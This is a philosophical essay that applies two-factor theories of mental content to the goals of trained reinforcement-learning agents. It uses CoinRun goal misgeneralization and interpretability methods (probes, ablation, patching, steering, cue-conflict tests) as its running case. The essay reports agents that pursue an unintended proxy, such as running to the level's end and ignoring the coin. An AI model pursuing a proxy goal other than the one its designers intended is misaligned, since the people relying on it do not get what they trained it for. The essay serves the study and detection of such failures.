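# Testing what a trained agent's goal is: evidence about its internal role and its reference

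## Two factors in the content of a goal: internal role and reference

In the philosophy of mind, a two-factor theory holds that the content of a mental state has two components. The first is the state's role inside the thinker, which covers what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it helps to cause. The second is what the state is about in the outside world. Philosophers developed these theories in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly for beliefs and word meanings. Goals also have content, since a goal is always a goal of bringing something about, and the same split applies to the goals of artificial agents, which are computer programs that learn to choose actions in a game or another environment.

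Suppose designers train an agent on a simple video game. Each level runs from left to right past obstacles, and a coin always lies at the right-hand end. The agent is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a move. When the agent touches the coin, it receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the moves that led to the reward more likely. After enough levels, the agent reaches the coin nearly every time. Is its goal the coin, or the right-hand end of the level?

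The coin is the *intended objective*, the outcome the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent's behaviour fits equally well with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin in a game called CoinRun, agents often ran past it. It is less clear what would make it true that an agent has one goal rather than the other. Suppose an engineer finds a state in the network that becomes active whenever a yellow disc appears on the screen and steers the agent towards the disc. She now knows a good deal about how the state works, but she may still not know whether it is about coins, yellow discs of any kind, or whatever used to bring reward. Tracing the wiring further would not obviously tell her.

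### Twin Earth and the morning star

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment holds a thinker's internal state fixed and changes the world around her. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its inhabitants call "water", is the compound XYZ instead of H2O. A person on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth are in the same internal state when each thinks what she would express as "water is wet", but the first person's thought is about H2O and her duplicate's is about XYZ.

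Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes a version of the Twin Earth thought experiment in which he and his twin each notice that their trousers are on fire, think that water puts out fires, and jump into the nearest swimming pool. The same explanation covers both jumps, regardless of what the pools contain. In another version, a teenager on each planet thinks "Michael Jackson struts". The Twin Earth star cannot strut, and a stuntman does it for him. So the Earth teenager's thought is true and the Twin Earth teenager's is false, although nothing relevant in their heads differs.

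In Gottlob Frege's older example, by contrast, the reference is the same and the role differs. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. If an expression's meaning were simply its reference to a thing, the two would mean the same, and nobody could deny that the morning star is the evening star without self-contradiction. But people can, as Fodor and LePore point out in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991) when they set out the case against theories of meaning that rely on reference alone. The two expressions license different inferences, and part of mastering "the morning star" is being ready to infer that the thing rises in the morning.

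Two beliefs with the same reference can differ in internal role, and this difference can affect behaviour. If Ned Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he leaps to the side. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" while thinking he is Napoleon, he may well stay where he is. Block observes that both beliefs ascribe the same danger to the same man.

A theory that makes content a matter of internal role alone cannot account for Twin Earth, where reference changes while role stays the same. A theory that makes it a matter of reference alone has trouble with Venus, because "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to it but differ in role. Hartry Field, Colin McGinn, Brian Loar and Block responded with theories that include both factors.

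### Where the role ends

In Block's version, the internal component is *conceptual role*: the way a representation interacts with other representations in reasoning and deliberation, mediating between sensory input and behaviour. In his example, the arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal", a sentence in a thinker's internal language, means "if ... then" when, for instance, adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to block "Felix is a cat". Conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that bear on inference and decision, much as what Block calls the culinary role of herring includes only some of their effects. It also includes what a thought would have done if the stimuli or the other states had been different (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). For a neural network, this means that a state's role extends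 to inputs the network has never received.

These roles extend roughly as far as the skin. Their inputs are stimuli at the body's surface, or the signals that the senses pass inward, and their outputs are bodily movements or the brain's motor commands. *Narrow content* is the aspect of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the thinker, so exact duplicates share it. *Wide content* is the aspect that depends on which things outside the thinker the state refers to.

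Narrow content does not determine reference, but on Block's account it determines how reference depends on context. In symbols, a role *r* fixes a function *f_r* from contexts to referents. For the role of "water", *f_r*(Earth) = H2O and *f_r*(Twin Earth) = XYZ. Block argues for this with an example from Saul Kripke, in which Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did and was really an itinerant Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. People who accept this will say that Moses did not do those things, rather than that there never was a Moses. According to Block, this fact about how names work in people's thinking is what makes a name refer to the person at the far end of the right causal chain, whether or not he fits the descriptions that go with the name.

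Gilbert Harman's theory has only one component, because his roles extend into the world outside the head. For Harman, something is the concept of red partly because of its involvement in the perception of red objects. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and his own "short-armed". He objects that Harman has to keep adding to what the roles include. If an Earthling lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home that she is surrounded by water, her perception and action at that moment connect her word to XYZ, which would make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he has to say that the role involves the substance the word picks out in its *normal* context. A person can also refer to Aristotle after merely overhearing a conversation about him, and to cover this case the role would have to include other speakers going back to the distant past. With these additions, the part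 of the role outside the head looks very much like a theory of reference. The part inside the head is Block's narrow factor, so he concluded that the dispute might be merely verbal.

Block later found a real difference between the one-factor and two-factor theories, saying in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993) that they are equivalent only if neither is holistic. A holistic theory counts *every* inference a word takes part in as part of its role. Under holism, someone who first asserts and later denies that toads cause warts has changed the role of "toad". If role is all there is to meaning, it is hard to say that she now denies what she used to assert. A two-factor theorist can confine the holism to the narrow factor, internal role, and say that the truth condition has not changed. This is also useful for artificial agents, because a little further training changes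 many of a network's internal connections at once, and we may still want to say that its goal is about the same thing.

Drawing the line where Block does is also practical for a neural network, because the boundary is easy to find. An image comes in and a choice of move goes out. Two copies of a network with the same weights have the same short-armed roles wherever they are installed. Their long-armed roles can differ, so an engineer who knew all the weights might still not know a network's long-armed roles.

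### From beliefs to goals

The two-factor scheme for beliefs applies to goals with little change, except that a goal is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. A *goal state* is an internal state of an agent that helps determine which outcome the agent's actions aim at. Its *role factor* consists of its causal relations, within the agent, to inputs, other internal states and the selection of actions. Its effect on planning and choice matters most. Its *reference factor* is what in the world the state is about, and so what would satisfy it.

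Both classic cases have versions about desires. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, who was the same woman. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, takes this example from Jerry Fodor and says it is sensible to treat these as separate desires, because they play different parts in Oedipus's reasoning. For Twin Earth, Block imagines a tour bus with passengers from both planets. If attitudes are classified by what they refer to, only the Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking gasoline, since the Twin Earthlings have no attitudes towards water at all. Block thinks psychology also needs a narrow classification, because nothing in the passengers' genes or in the stimulation they have received could explain such a difference. Their desires still differ in what would satisfy them. An Earthling who wants water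 and drinks a glass of XYZ will feel content, but her desire will not have been satisfied, because XYZ is not water.

So what ends a pursuit can differ from what satisfies the goal. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, illustrates this with a desire for chocolate. J. T. Whyte had proposed that a simple desire is for whatever makes it go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led there. A fake with exactly the taste, smell and crunch of chocolate would do both, even though the desire was for chocolate. Shojaeenejad avoids this problem by starting from desires for sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste, which a fake satisfies just as well as the real thing. One could similarly say that the game agent's goal concerns a pattern on the screen and not a coin. That would be a substantive claim about reference, which does not follow from the fact that the network's only input is an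 image.

A goal state also has to be kept apart from a belief about where the target is. In an artificial agent the "belief" may be no more than an internal estimate of the coin's position, but it affects the choice of moves as much as the goal does. Suppose the designers move the coin to the middle of the level:

| Goal state is about | Internal estimate of the coin's position | What the agent does |
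| --- | --- | --- |
| the coin | the middle (correct) | stops at the coin |
| the coin | the right-hand end (out of date) | runs past the coin |
| the right-hand end | the middle (correct) | runs past the coin |

The last two agents make the same run for different reasons. The second has the intended goal but is wrong about the level, while the third has a different goal and no such error. Their behaviour might diverge later. If the second agent reaches the end and finds nothing there, it has a reason to turn back, provided that it can revise its estimate of the level. An engineer who could correct that estimate without changing anything else could also tell the two apart, because only the second agent would change course.

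The same difficulty arises more generally in explaining what gives beliefs and desires their content. Success semantics, which Shojaeenejad defends, holds that a state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil them if P were true. In its rudimentary form, it also holds that a state is a desire for S if it tends to cause behaviour that would bring about S if the agent's beliefs were true. Each definition presupposes the other, and Shojaeenejad avoids this circularity by starting with desires for sensations, whose content does not depend on any belief. Someone who watches an agent run to the right has no such starting point, so any goal she infers from the run depends on what she assumes the agent's estimates are.

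The network might also have no goal state. It might have learned only a set of habits, such as moving right and jumping when something is in the way. It would still have a *behavioural objective*, the outcome its actions appear to optimise, which we can describe without any view about what is inside the network. But it would have no goal state that could refer to the coin or the right-hand end.

### What keeps role and reference matched

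One objection is that if content has two components, something ought to explain why they fit together. This objection is usually associated with Fodor and Ernest LePore, but the *Why Meaning* paper makes a different one, about how the meanings of phrases depend on the meanings of words. Fodor made the objection about fit in *Psychosemantics* (1987), from which Senor quotes it at length.

The argument uses the Twin Earth example. My twin's thought "water is wet" has the same role as mine. If a thought's role determines which proposition it expresses, then his thought also expresses the proposition that water is wet, and it is true if and only if water is wet. But his thought is causally connected to XYZ, so it is also true if and only if XYZ is wet. The theory therefore gives one thought two incompatible truth conditions. Fodor adds that the theory allows much worse cases, such as a thought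 that gets the truth condition *dogs are animals* from its causal connections and *grass is purple* from its role. A comparable goal state would be causally connected to coins but have the internal role of a state for avoiding obstacles, and it is hard to say what would satisfy it.

Senor replies that Fodor has misdescribed the theory. Fodor's argument requires each factor to supply its own truth condition, which no two-factor theorist claims. Block treats the factors as aspects or determinants of content, neither of which is a content by itself. McGinn treats a content as an ordered pair of a truth condition and a conceptual role. The role adds how the thinker represents the thing, and there is no second truth condition for it to conflict with. Senor also says that the theory would be strange on Fodor's reading: if the two factors gave different truth conditions, every belief would conflict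 with itself, and if they gave the same one, one factor would be redundant.

Block's 1993 paper supports this, although it was answering the argument about phrases. In its example, Block says "Feynman was a genius", which is true. His twin says the same thing on a planet where the man called Feynman is a front for a shy genius who feeds him his lines, so the twin's statement is false. The two speakers are duplicates and share their narrow content. Narrow content by itself is therefore neither true nor false, and it has no truth condition.

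I think it is fair to say that this disposes of the contradiction.

It does less to prevent the odd pairings. An ordered pair can have any two members, so McGinn's definition allows a role suited to one thing to be paired with a truth condition about another. Block does more to prevent such pairings, because on his account role fixes the function from surroundings to referent. The role and the surroundings together determine the referent, so the two factors cannot combine at random.

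Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, argues that this link explains too little. In her reading, Block's function determines only which *theory* of reference is correct for a term, and does not explain how a thinker's ability to tell things apart becomes connected to the particular things the term refers to. She holds that a theory of content suitable for psychology must explain how the two factors are connected, which requires an account of how a thinker learns concepts by interacting with the world. She thinks two-factor theories fail because their proponents cannot give such an account without giving up the independence of the factors.

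Her demand does suggest an answer for trained networks, whose learning process is on record. The same training shapes what a goal state responds to and what it does. In the coin game, each reward follows contact with a coin, and each resulting adjustment can change both how the network responds to the screen and which moves follow. A state that responded to coins but drove the agent away from them would reduce its reward, and training would tend to alter that state. Perhaps, then, this shared training process produces the match that Fodor found missing. This suggestion is an extrapolation from an argument about thinkers who use language, not an experimental result.

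Even if this suggestion is right, training can match role to reference only as precisely as the training levels allow. Training would work against a state that confused coins with obstacles, because that mistake loses reward. But it can't distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, because on every training level the agent reaches both or neither. The suggestion also assumes that an agent's history helps determine what its states refer to, which is false on some theories of reference. Even if history does count, we still need a reason why the goal state should refer to the coin alone, since "the coin or the right-hand end" fits the record of rewards just as well.

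## The tests and what each one measures

The training record fits the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level equally well. To tell which goal the agent has, an engineer can look inside the network or put the agent in a level unlike any it trained on.

The coin agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the training program gives the agent a number, called the *reward*, at each step. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a reward of 10 for touching the coin in CoinRun and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing moves: it takes an observation and returns a probability for each possible move. Their agents have two parts, which share their early layers. The *actor* computes the policy. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training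 uses this estimate to work out which moves turned out better than expected. Once training stops, only the actor chooses moves. A state that affects only the critic's estimate is therefore not a goal state, even if it closely tracks coins.

### Information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should aim to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or having it as a goal. A list of the concepts active in a network would not distinguish *kill humans* from *don't kill humans*, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both cases. Knowing the proposition would still not identify the attitude, since a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may be trying to start one. Similarly, a state in the coin agent that represents the coin's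 position could be part of a map of the level or part of the agent's pursuit of the coin.

To say which attitudes a network has, we need a theory of what gives internal states their content, which philosophers call psychosemantics. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. Under the information principle, a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. Under the use principle, a state represents X roughly "when it drives further processing and behavior directed at X". The first principle concerns what leads to the state and the second concerns its effects. The information principle works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles those concepts better but often leaves the content indeterminate, so theories increasingly appeal to both.

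He then sorts the laboratory methods by the same two principles. Probing relies on information, and causal tracing, a form of activation patching, relies almost entirely on use.

Neither principle coincides with role or with reference. As Chalmers words them, both mention X, which may be a coin in the level, whereas Block's role factor stops at the network's input and output. A laboratory method directly shows only what happens between input and output, and the experimenter's choice of images supplies the connection to coins. If the "relevant conditions" are the training levels, a state that correlates with the coin correlates just as well with the right-hand end of the level.

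A test based on correlation also has to allow for mistaken representations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that on Fred Dretske's account a state can carry the information that there is a coin only if there is one. If representing a coin also required a coin to be there, no agent could mistake a yellow disc for a coin. They add that other notions of information are looser.

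### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations, which are the values its units take on a particular input. To build a coin probe, the engineer runs the trained agent on a few thousand screens, saves one layer's activations for each, and labels each screen with the coin's position. She trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the agent's weights, and then checks its accuracy on screens she held back. High accuracy shows that a classifier of this kind can recover the coin's position from this layer's activations.

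Recovering information with a probe does not show that the agent uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the networks saw only sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the judgement. Probes still recovered tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one architecture the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the same architecture started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%.

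The coin agent raises a similar problem. The coin's pixels enter its network whether or not it is seeking coins, and an agent heading for the right-hand end of the level might never discard that information. The engineer also cannot train her probe on ordinary levels alone, because the coin and the end of the level are in the same place there. She has to move some coins first, so even this internal method needs an altered environment.

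Chalmers concludes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because a probe needs labelled examples. Labels are easy to get for a board game or a screen, but labelling screens by what the agent is pursuing requires an independent way to find that out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and confirming them by other means, such as intervention.

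### Ablation

*Ablation* removes part of the network's computation. The engineer overwrites the activations of some units with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and watches how the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent stops jumping for coins, its jumping depended on those units in some way.

That is a fairly weak conclusion, because the same activations may carry several kinds of information, and zeroing them removes all of it. The later layers may also never receive zeros in normal operation, so the agent may fail simply because its network is in an abnormal state. A negative result can mislead too, because other components may compensate for the missing ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components in language models that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study the backups restored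 about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation made the original components look much less important than they were.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to check a probe. They told a language model to answer factual questions falsely and split its activations into separate features. They then ranked the features twice, by how much a truth probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two lists shared only about 12% of their top features. On statements not used in the ranking, removing features from both lists flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for features from the probe's list alone and 1% for random features. The gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is modest, and smaller than the paper's headline contrast of up to 27% against 6%.

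In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, and its answers became no more accurate. The features clearly affect the answer, but they seem to push the model towards the output "True" rather than track whether the statement is true.

### Activation patching

Patching replaces some activations in one run with activations from a run on a different input, which lets an engineer ask a more precise question than ablation does. Suppose two screens differ only in whether the coin is to the agent's left or right. The engineer runs the network on the left-coin screen and saves the activations. She then runs it on the right-coin screen, but overwrites one layer, or a handful of units, with the saved values and lets the computation continue. If the agent now tends to move left, the patched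 activations carry a difference that affects its choice. She can repeat this for every part of the network. Researchers also call the method resampling, and have applied it to the channels that respond to cheese in a maze agent.

A positive result concerns only the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a run on "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that deal with the language. In the coin experiment, the two screens differ in the position of a coin and equally in the position of a yellow disc. The engineer can therefore learn that the state drives the agent's moves without learning whether it is about the coin or the yellow disc.

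The direction of the patch also matters, because testing only one direction can miss most of the mechanism. Suppose the agent jumps when it sees a coin on a ledge and walks on when the ledge is empty. Copying activations from the coin run into the empty run, called denoising, tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the jump. Copying from the empty run into the coin run, called noising, tests whether they are *necessary* for it. If the jump requires both components A and B, denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other is still in its no-coin state, but noising either one stops the jump. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the jump, while noising only one has no effect because the other still produces it.

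Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and patching to an image network that they had trained to count black shapes. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, which every layer updates. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the vectors of the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching these vectors left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but when the researchers replaced a shape's vector in a one-shape image with the same shape's vector from a two-shape image, the network answered "two". They saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. Although the experiment used one network and a toy task, it shows that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for information to affect a network's answer.

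Patching can also give misleading results. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, cites earlier work showing that patching a chosen direction in a network's activations can change behaviour even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction.

### Steering

*Steering* means adding to or overwriting an agent's activations during a run to change its behaviour. For example, the engineer could take a layer's average activations on screens with a coin, subtract its average on screens without one, and add the difference while the agent faces an empty corridor. If the agent then moves as if heading for a coin, the added pattern can drive its moves.

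Steering shows only that the altered activity is able to change the network's behavior, since the engineer may have pushed the network into a condition that never arises in ordinary play. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as fragile, with effects that depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the push, the inputs and the architecture. The evidence is better when a probe has first identified what to change. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers used probes to find the activity corresponding to a black tile on a particular square. They changed it to the activity for a white tile, and the network's next moves suited a white tile.

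The information a single internal state carries can also differ from how the model uses it. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the feature. So the feature may be about bridges more generally when judged by what activates it, even though it is about the Golden Gate Bridge when judged by its effects.

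The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the part of the network that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. Patching and steering are good ways to find vehicles, but they can't distinguish between two candidate contents that would lead to the same behaviour on the inputs tested.

### Changing the environment

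In a *distribution-shift test*, the engineer stops training and, without altering the network, records what the agent does in levels that differ from the training levels. These might have new backgrounds or harder obstacles, with the coin still at the right-hand end. If the agent still gets there, its ability to run and jump has carried over, but she can't tell from this whether it was pursuing the coin.

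A *cue-conflict test* separates features that always occurred together in training. For example, if the coin was always at the end of the level, the experimenter moves it to the middle and changes as little else as possible, so that unfamiliar scenery cannot explain the result. An agent that goes for the coin is following a different cue from one that ignores it and runs to the end. If the agent falls into a pit, the test gives no evidence about which cue it was following.

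The test separates only the cues the experimenter thought to separate. With the coin in the middle, the right-hand end of the level still coincides with the wall there and with the place an agent would reach by always moving right. There are theorems about how far behaviour of any kind can narrow down an agent's objective, but even a single well-chosen episode can rule out many possible objectives.

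### What one episode is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. Let C be the hypothesis that the agent's goal is the coin, E the hypothesis that it is the right-hand end, and *e* something the agent does. Then:

P(C | *e*) / P(E | *e*) = [P(C) / P(E)] × [P(*e* | C) / P(*e* | E)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed behavior is under each hypothesis. In every training episode, the agent runs to the right-hand end and touches the coin. A competent agent with either goal would do this, so the ratio is 1, and even a hundred thousand such episodes leave the odds unchanged.

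Suppose the engineer moves the coin and the agent runs past it. The numbers in this example are invented. She initially thinks C is four times as likely as E, so the probability of C is 0.8. An agent that wants the coin would miss it 5% of the time through clumsiness. An agent that wants the right-hand end would run past the coin 80% of the time and bump into it by accident the other 20%. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. The odds therefore fall from 4:1 in favour of C to 4:1 against, and the probability of C falls to 0.2. After a second such run, if it counts as independent evidence, the odds are 64:1 against C.

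This calculation leaves out the agent that wants the coin but runs past it because of an out-of-date estimate. Suppose the engineer divides her 0.8 into 0.6 for "wants the coin and has located it" and 0.2 for "wants the coin but has an out-of-date estimate", and gives the second kind of agent the same 80% chance of running past:

| Hypothesis | Before the test | After one run past the coin | After two |
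| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wants the coin, has located it | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| wants the coin, out-of-date estimate | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| wants the right-hand end | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The total probability that the agent wants the coin drops only to about one half. More runs of the same kind will not lower it further, because the two surviving hypotheses have a likelihood ratio of 1 in this test, just as the original pair did in training. The engineer needs a different test, such as checking whether the agent turns back at the end.

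The rule also applies to internal evidence. If networks with either goal nearly always encode the coin's position, a successful coin probe has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds. A patching result could change them much more if one hypothesis predicts it and the other does not.

### Agents and devices

Both hypotheses in the example assume that the agent is pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues deal with this assumption in their formal definition of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended objective. Following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where a policy went and what it did. On one explanation the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function *R*. On the other it is a "device", a fixed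 rule *d* that maps observations to moves with no objective behind it. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt and η_dev are prior probabilities over reward functions and over devices. The first sum adds up how likely an agent with each candidate objective would be to produce the trajectory, weighted by the prior. The second does the same for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for its trajectories there. Applying Bayes' rule again shows which objective the policy appears to pursue, since the posterior probability of *R* is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

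The researchers tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate objectives were to reach a particular accessible square, for each such square, or to reach the goal wherever it happened to be, all with equal prior probability. An agent in this model heads for its objective but sometimes moves at random, and the calculation averages over how often. A device sees only what kind of cell lies ahead of it and has a set response to each kind. Rather than train networks for this experiment, the researchers generated trajectories by rule:

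| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old position, after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets the one memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

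A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. With equal prior weight on agents and devices, the last column is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), though the printed logarithms are too coarse to reproduce 0.0674 exactly. Neither explanation fits the random wandering well, but the device explanation fits it slightly better. The misgeneralizing policy looks as much like an agent as the policy that reliably finds the goal, but it counts as misgeneralization because it earns low reward.

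The first two rows come from the same policy, which always goes to one fixed square. When the goal is on that square, the hypotheses "reach this square" and "reach the goal" assign the same probability to every step, so the posterior cannot separate them. After the goal moves, the two hypotheses predict different paths.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define in general, and that the computation becomes intractable in large environments. The definition also depends only on trajectories. A network that had memorised the correct move for every square would get the same score as one that represented its destination and planned a route, because both would take the same paths. So a probability of 0.9999 supports a claim about the policy's behavioural objective, but does not show that the network has an internal goal state.

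### Dividing the evidence

According to most current theories of content, which are externalist, what a state is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, as Putnam argued. Chalmers accepts that this complicates interpreting AI systems and offers three responses. The interpreter can include facts about the environment in her evidence. She can consider only narrow content, which he thinks is enough for many purposes. Or she can use environmental facts where she has them and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the coin agent, a comparable description might be "the round yellow thing in this level". That would help predict the agent's next move but not settle whether a yellow counterfeit would satisfy the goal.

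Probes, ablation, patching and steering show how a state connects to inputs, to other states and to the choice of moves, so they bear on the role factor. Cue-conflict tests show which things in the world the agent's behaviour follows when those things are separated. These tests can bear on the reference factor, but they also bear on role, because a state's role includes what it would do on inputs the network has never received, such as a screen with the coin in the middle. An engineer with the full weights could compute the agent's move on that screen without running the game. The moved-coin test therefore supports a claim about reference only when combined with some view of how behaviour and surroundings determine what a goal is about.

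## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

The coin agent of the last two sections is a simplified version of a real one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they were not trained on. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like. A level ends when the agent touches the coin or dies by hitting an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

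Two features of this design affect how we should read the tests. The screen scrolls with the agent and shows only the part of the level around it, so for most of a run the coin is out of sight and the agent has to keep going right whatever its goal is. Touching the coin also ends the level, so training doesn't shape what the agent does after reaching it.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

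An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it acted as if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced their moves somewhat, but not enough to draw them to it reliably.

They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. When this was done in just 2% of the levels, agents ran past the coin much less often, and a larger share reduced this further. The same kind of network can therefore learn to go for the coin when a small part of its training requires it, so the default agent's failure does not come from an inability to learn about coins. In those few levels, running past the coin loses reward, so the training record no longer fits both goals equally well.

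Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs. They varied the range of coin positions rather than the share of unusual levels. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. The default agent again ran to the end, and it scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible. This is slightly at odds with the baseline result of Langosco and colleagues, where the coin seemed to have some effect, but both results may be right because the agents differed in algorithm and architecture.

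*CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in an agent retrained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Later work used other environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained maze agents on one or two target objects in turn and found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods for reducing such failures in grid worlds.

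### The actor, the critic and the wall

When the coin is in the middle of the level, an agent heading for the end behaves the same as one heading for the wall at the end. While trying to distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts of their agent had learned different things.

The researchers first tested the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but they cautioned that these maps could not rule out some influence from the coin.

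Next they let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If the actor had been aiming for the places the critic rated highest, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic had learned to value the wall.

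It may seem odd that one system can have two targets, given that the critic helps to train the actor. In a simplified version of the calculation, the training program scores each move by

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward for the move, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ is a discount factor, here 0.999. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than the critic expected, and training makes it more likely in similar situations. On the training levels, a step that brings the agent closer to the end wall tends to raise *V*, so moves to the right tend to score well. The actor can collect all of this credit by moving right whenever possible. It does not also have to learn that the wall is a good place to stop, because the level is over by then. A step beyond a permeable wall would lower *V* and score badly, and further training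 might well teach the actor to stop. But after training nothing computes δ any more.

Only the actor chooses moves once training is over, so an engineer who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would find the wrong one. The critic's estimate is more like a belief. It predicts reward, and the prediction is false at a wall with no coin. In this respect the critic resembles the agent with the out-of-date estimate of the coin's position. But the resemblance doesn't support the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin, because an agent misled about where the coin is has to act on its mistake, and the critic's false prediction isn't what sends the actor to the right.

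### A coin feature in a network that ignores coins

In 2020, before anyone had published these tests, interpretability researchers studied the internals of a CoinRun network. They trained it on the original game for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single image. Since the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the critic's estimate of future reward amounts to the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

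The researchers used *attribution*, which divides the credit for a network's output among the activations of an earlier layer. Their version starts with the layer's activations at zero and raises them gradually to their actual values, adding up how sensitive the output is to each activation along the way. The shares sum to the difference between the actual output and the output with the layer at zero. They then grouped activations that tended to contribute together. Several of the resulting features matched objects in the game, including buzzsaws, enemies moving left and coins. The coin feature usually raised the critic's estimate.

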